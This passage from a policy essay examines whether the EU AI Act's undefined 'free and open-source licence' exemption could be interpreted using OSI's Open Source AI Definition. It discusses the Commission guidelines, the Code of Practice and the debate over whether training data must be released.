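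The guidelines cover only general-purpose models. The exemption for AI systems in Article 2(12) uses the same undefined phrase, and enforcement there falls largely to national authorities, which could interpret the phrase differently.

### Should the Act be more precise?

Kazeeva finds the Act's provisions "inconsistent and confusing". Recital 102 first links openness to publishing the weights and information on the model, then adds that a licence is open source "also when" it grants certain freedoms. She infers that either might be enough under the recital, whereas Article 53(2) requires both. On a simpler reading, the recital's earlier sentence is about transparency, and "also when" may mean only that a licence remains open source if it requires credit and comparable terms. In any case, the article prevails over the recital, so a provider of a general-purpose model must meet both conditions.

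Kazeeva's stronger criticism is that the Act does not explain what "information on the model architecture", which providers must publish, includes, or whether it extends to source code. The French consultancy inno3, in *Open Source and AI*, reads the Act as requiring access to code, while Kazeeva concludes that it omits the code used to train and run the model. The guidelines now list what information on usage must cover, including the model's capabilities and limitations, but they do not settle whether providers must publish code. Neither the Act nor the guidelines require providers to disclose training data for a model to count as open source, as Recital 104 acknowledges.

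Kazeeva expects this vagueness to encourage "openish" models, which are open enough to claim the exemption but not open as programmers use the word. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) similarly warns that companies could exploit the missing definition to avoid regulation while contributing little of value to the public. The guidelines have blocked the most obvious way to do this by ruling out non-commercial licences and user limits. The exemption also offers only a modest benefit, and companies probably gain more from using the "open source" label in their marketing.

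Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank, objected to the Act's reliance on licences. He endorsed the American lawyer Michael Weinberg's view that judging openness in AI takes "a more complex analysis than simply looking at a license", and complained that the Act's drafters had looked only at the licence. That fairly describes Article 2(12), where the licence is the only test of openness, but not Article 53(2), which also requires developers to publish the weights and other information. Tarkowski's complaint is similar to one implied in Piana's slides, but more explicit.

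There is a reasonable case for leaving the term flexible. Legislators adopted the Act in June 2024, four months before the Open Source Initiative finished its definition, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that there is still no single agreed one. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for assessing the openness of music-generating models, notes the concern that strict requirements may exclude models that contribute to the open-source ecosystem without fully complying. The Commission can also revise its guidelines much faster than legislators can amend an article.

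These are good reasons to keep technical detail, such as which files a developer must publish, out of the Act, but weaker reasons to leave basic conditions to recitals and guidelines. Whether a developer may charge for support or forbid military use does not depend on how the technology develops. Legislators could have answered both questions in 2024 or when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they left "open source" undefined both times.

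## Whether the Open Source AI Definition could guide regulators and courts

Piana has not said on record that regulators or judges should use the OSAID to interpret the AI Act. He came closest in Turin, when he gave the Act as a reason for having a definition. In his comment to The New Stack, which Cassel reported a week later, he explained only why the definition leaves room for change. He said that "our collective understanding of what AI does" is limited and that people will learn more by using it.

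Piana's colleagues at OSI explicitly make the argument he only implied. Jordan Maris, OSI's policy analyst in Brussels, previously worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer. In a 2025 forum discussion of OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Maris says he was responsible for the open-source exemption and that nobody knew at the time what open-source AI meant. His slide presentation *Why Europe needs the OSAID* also quotes an adviser who worked on the law as saying, "everybody is wondering: what is Open Source AI?" Maris now has a professional interest in calling the exemption vague, but he is also criticizing his own work, which people rarely do.

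Maris worried that Meta had already offered lawmakers a simple answer, that a model is open source if its weights are available. This appealed to them because it avoided every awkward question about training data. According to Maris's slides, there are only two visions of open-source AI in Brussels, "Meta's, and the ...". That leaves out people who want a stricter test than OSI's, including the Free Software Foundation.

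Maffulli argues that open source is a threshold rather than a spectrum, according to the Open Source Initiative's report on the talks he and Maris gave in Amsterdam in 2025. A threshold suits the AI Act because a provider either has an exemption or does not.

### How a private definition could enter EU law

The quickest route would be for the Commission to adopt all or part of the OSAID when it next revises its guidelines. But the Commission wrote its own tests in July 2025, nine months after OSI released the definition. The Commission could also encourage providers to use the OSAID through a code of practice, although they can decline to sign.

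Technical standards have more legal weight. Private European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that such a standard forms part of EU law. But these standards explain how to meet a duty, so they would be an odd place to decide who is exempt from it.

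The remaining route is through the courts. In *Deckmyn* (2014), the Court of Justice interpreted "parody", which EU copyright law leaves undefined. It gave the word a single meaning for the whole EU, based on everyday usage and the context and purpose of the law. A judge who took the same approach to "free and open-source licence" could treat the OSAID as evidence of what people in the field mean by the term.

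The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) would be fairly weak evidence of what the AI Act means by open source. OSI, a Californian non-profit, published it after legislators had adopted the Act, so it cannot show what they had in mind. EU legislators have also defined related terms themselves, in the Interoperable Europe Act and in the Cyber Resilience Act, which describes free and open-source software as freely accessible, usable, modifiable and redistributable. A European judge would probably consult those laws before the OSAID.

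The Act's wording is a bigger obstacle, because the exemptions depend on a "free and open-source licence" and the OSAID defines an open-source AI. OSI's older definition covers licences, and it had been in use for 26 years when legislators adopted the Act. Its rule against restricting fields of use makes as much sense for a model as for a word processor, although Piana told his audience in Turin that the older definition's rules no longer make sense for AI. A judge could use that definition to determine whether "freely" means "for any purpose".

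Regulators and courts could hardly read OSI's newer requirements, for training code and data information, into the Act. Article 53(2) already lists what providers must publish, and according to Recital 104, an open model may reveal little about its training data. Legislators would have to amend the article to add these requirements.

OSI cannot impose its definition either. Maffulli told Davies, in *Open source AI now has a definition*, that OSI has no "strong powers to enforce it", though he added that courts around the world were beginning to recognise the importance of the open source definition. He was speaking in March 2024, before the OSAID existed. The best-known case is the American *Neo4j v PureThink* (2022), in which a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a company from advertising its software as free and open source. That case concerned misleading advertising, so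 it offers little guidance on how a European court would read a legal exemption.

### What OSI achieved in the Code of Practice

OSI has had more success arguing about particular clauses. It joined the drafting of the Commission's Code of Practice in 2024. Early drafts required providers to have acceptable use policies, which list what users may not do with a model, and to prohibit certain uses. Doing this would break rule 6 of the Open Source Definition, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, so developers would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source.

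The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected in the first round of feedback, but the second draft was no better, so OSI wrote to the chairs together with like-minded organisations. According to OSI, the third draft, of 11 March 2025, no longer required open-source developers to adopt an acceptable use policy or ban particular uses. Maris explained on the forum that the policies had become optional for every provider, including the large closed ones, although OSI would have been happy with an exemption for open source alone. In Maris's view, such policies make sense for a company that runs AI as a service but are "pretty much unenforceable" when people run a model on their own computers.

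The final Code of July 2025 kept these changes. Its documentation form lets a provider state that it has no acceptable use policy. Under its copyright chapter, open-source providers are expected to warn users in the model's documentation against infringing uses, so they do not have to ban those uses in the licence.

This was a useful result for open developers, although OSI was not the only organisation asking for it and closed companies had their own reasons to welcome optional policies. OSI based its argument on a rule from the 1990s, so the result does not show that officials accept the OSAID. None of the main EU texts on general-purpose models since then, including the guidelines, the final Code and the July 2026 amendments, has adopted it. OSI's report on the Amsterdam talks, which came after the guidelines, lists new open datasets, more openness from developers and government funding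 among the year's encouraging developments, but not official adoption of the OSAID.

### Four releases under both tests

The table compares the OSAID with the exemption in Article 53(2), as the Commission interprets it in its guidelines. The models are assumed to be free to download and to pose no systemic risk, although the Act presumes that the largest Llama 3.1 model poses such a risk.

| Release | OSAID | Article 53(2) and the guidelines |
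|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, with a limit on user numbers | Fails because of the limit, and because Meta has not published the training code or data information | Fails because of the limit |
| Weights alone under a permissive licence | Fails without training code and data information | Passes only if the provider adds information on architecture and usage |
| Weights, code and training data under open licences | Passes if the developer also documents the data fully | Passes if the provider adds information on architecture and usage |
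| Weights, code and data under an open licence that bans biological weapons work | Fails because users must be free to use it for any purpose | Probably passes, if the ban is proportionate |

The second row matters most in practice because many of the best-known open models, including DeepSeek's R1, come with a permissive licence and a technical description but without the training data or the complete training code. If the OSAID became the legal test, their providers would have to prepare the technical documentation, and those outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative.

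Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a legal comparison, finds that OSI also demands more detail about training data than the Act's compulsory summary and makes no exception for trade secrets. The article sees no conflict between the two standards because the Act controls access to the market and the OSAID controls a label. But if legislators made the OSAID the test for the exemption, a company might have to choose between keeping its trade secrets and getting the exemption.

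Regulators would benefit in return. A company that builds a high-risk system must meet the Act's standards for data quality, but the provider of the open model it uses may be exempt from giving it documentation. Data information would help fill that gap, as the Amsterdam report argues. The report adds that developers need it to check for bias, copyright problems and deliberately poisoned data. This is probably the best practical reason to bring part of the OSAID into the law.

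In the fourth row, the Commission is more permissive than OSI. Maris argues that copying existing legal restrictions into everyone's licences makes no sense, and that someone willing to build a biological weapon will not be deterred by a licence. A developer can satisfy both tests by leaving the ban out, because the guidelines allow safety terms but do not require them.

A developer could also meet the OSAID and still lose the exemption by charging for downloads. OSI has never objected to selling open-source software, but the guidelines rule out payment for access.

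### The objection about training data

Critics of the OSAID mainly object that it does not require developers to release their training data. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Schneier (2024) called the definition "terrible" because it allows secret data. He argued that training data is a neural network's source code because the network learns its behaviour from it. He accepted that OSI had a point about fields such as medicine, where developers often cannot legally share data, but proposed calling those models "open weights" instead.

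Maffulli replied under the post that an open-source system must release its weights, its code and "all the data that one can legally share". The adopted text is weaker, because it requires descriptions and directions but doesn't oblige a developer to hand over data that it could legally share. This omission would matter a great deal in a law, because companies would rely on the text, though it may not matter much in a community standard, where OSI can explain what it meant.

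Maris answered in the 2025 forum discussion that describing a dataset in the required detail is so much work that releasing it is almost always easier, and knew of no system that met the OSAID while withholding its data. Another participant, who had co-written a paper on the Act's exemption, replied that the categories of purchasable and private data left "a lot of wiggle room for bad-faith compliance". Both may be right, since developers had little reason to look for gaps in the definition when only a label was at stake, but would have more if it also gave them legal relief.

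In September 2024, before OSI adopted the definition, the Italian programmer Giacomo Tesio (2024) predicted on a mailing list that it would play a legal role and open an enormous loophole. He also circulated a list of objections to a draft, including that someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in a model if users could not see all the training data.

The loophole Tesio feared is already in the Act, which exempts open models from some duties even if the developer keeps the training data secret. Using the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) as the legal test would narrow the exemption. Tesio's objection works better as a reason to prefer a test that requires developers to release the data itself.

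Such a test would also create problems. Patients may let researchers train a model on their scans but not publish them. EU copyright law allows some training on protected works without allowing anyone to redistribute them. Maris also asks what would happen if a single copyrighted image turned up in a dataset that developers had believed to be free. Under a strict test, every model trained on that dataset could lose its exemption. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving developers time to correct honest mistakes, but that would not help developers who train models on medical records they cannot publish.

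Two other early critics had not changed their minds a year later. Amanda Brock, who heads the British organisation OpenUK and used to sit on OSI's board, told FOSS Force in 2025 that the new definition had encouraged others to write their own, including in a report sponsored by Meta. She would define openness separately for software, data, models and weights. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, pointed out that most AI vendors had not accepted OSI as an authority. These objections are a serious obstacle to persuading a court that the OSAID is the ordinary meaning of "open source". Well-known organisations such as Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation endorse it, but a judge would also hear that Perens thinks it is wrong.

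### Piana's replies

"No, Training data is not 'AI source code'", Piana wrote in his Turin slides. He very probably made the same argument at greater length in autumn 2024, in a reply to the OSI forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*. Tesio attributes the reply to him in *OSI continua a censurare anche ex-post*, a mailing-list post that criticises Piana's "confused" reading and accuses OSI of deleting Tesio's response. No second source confirms the attribution, but the reply closely matches the slides.

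Training data is only partly comparable to source code, because a developer can train a model's existing weights further without the original data. Tesio bet that nobody could reduce a language model's vocabulary, the list of text fragments it works with, without the training data. He would probably lose, because developers can use any large sample of a particular language to find the fragments it doesn't use, then delete the weights for them. But a developer who wants to be sure of removing the influence of certain documents has to retrain the model without them, which requires the rest of the data. Whether the data is "source code" therefore matters less than which changes an open-source licence is supposed to make possible.

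In his forum reply, Piana also claimed support from the Free Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind the GNU licences. The Foundation had announced in October 2024 that it was working on criteria for machine learning. Piana wrote that the Foundation agreed with OSI on the "very fundamental point" that training data is not source code in the usual sense. He noted that it accepted there could be valid moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records, and that using a model trained on such data could be "ethically excusable". He concluded that its position was very similar to OSI's and that it was not demanding free training data "in unequivocal terms".

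Piana was right about source code. Kooyman and Siewicz, two Free Software Foundation staff members, state in the slides for their February 2025 talk, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, that the non-software parts of a system have no equivalent of source code.

But his conclusion does not follow. In the announcement he was discussing, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025), the Foundation wrote that "we cannot say" an application is free "unless all its training data" and the scripts for processing it respect the four freedoms. The Foundation would therefore call a model trained on private medical records nonfree, even if a hospital had a good excuse for using it. OSI could call the same model open source, so the two organizations disagree on the question a regulator would need to answer.

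The Foundation's later statements show more clearly that it agrees with OSI about freedom of use but not about data. Its speakers said in the February talk, *Free Software Foundation's FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications (2025)*, that users cannot fully exercise their freedoms without the training data, and that further training cannot remove a bias the model has learned. They wanted to classify systems as free or nonfree, without exceptions for difficult cases. In March 2026, the Foundation called on Anthropic to share "complete training inputs with every user", according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. A month later, it repeated that users need those inputs and rejected licences that prohibit harmful uses, as Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports.

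Piana warned against drawing final conclusions while the Free Software Foundation was still working on its text. PulseAugur's *Free Software Foundation defines criteria for freedom in machine learning*, an automated news summary, reports that the working group has finished and that the Foundation is drafting a formal definition that will require free training data.

Piana's remaining reply, given to The New Stack, is that OSI can change the definition as people learn more. This is sensible for a standard that developers adopt voluntarily, but less attractive in a law backed by fines, because a vote by OSI's board could change which companies have to comply. Legislators could avoid this by citing version 1.0 by its date, but they would then have to amend the law each time they wanted to adopt OSI's improvements.
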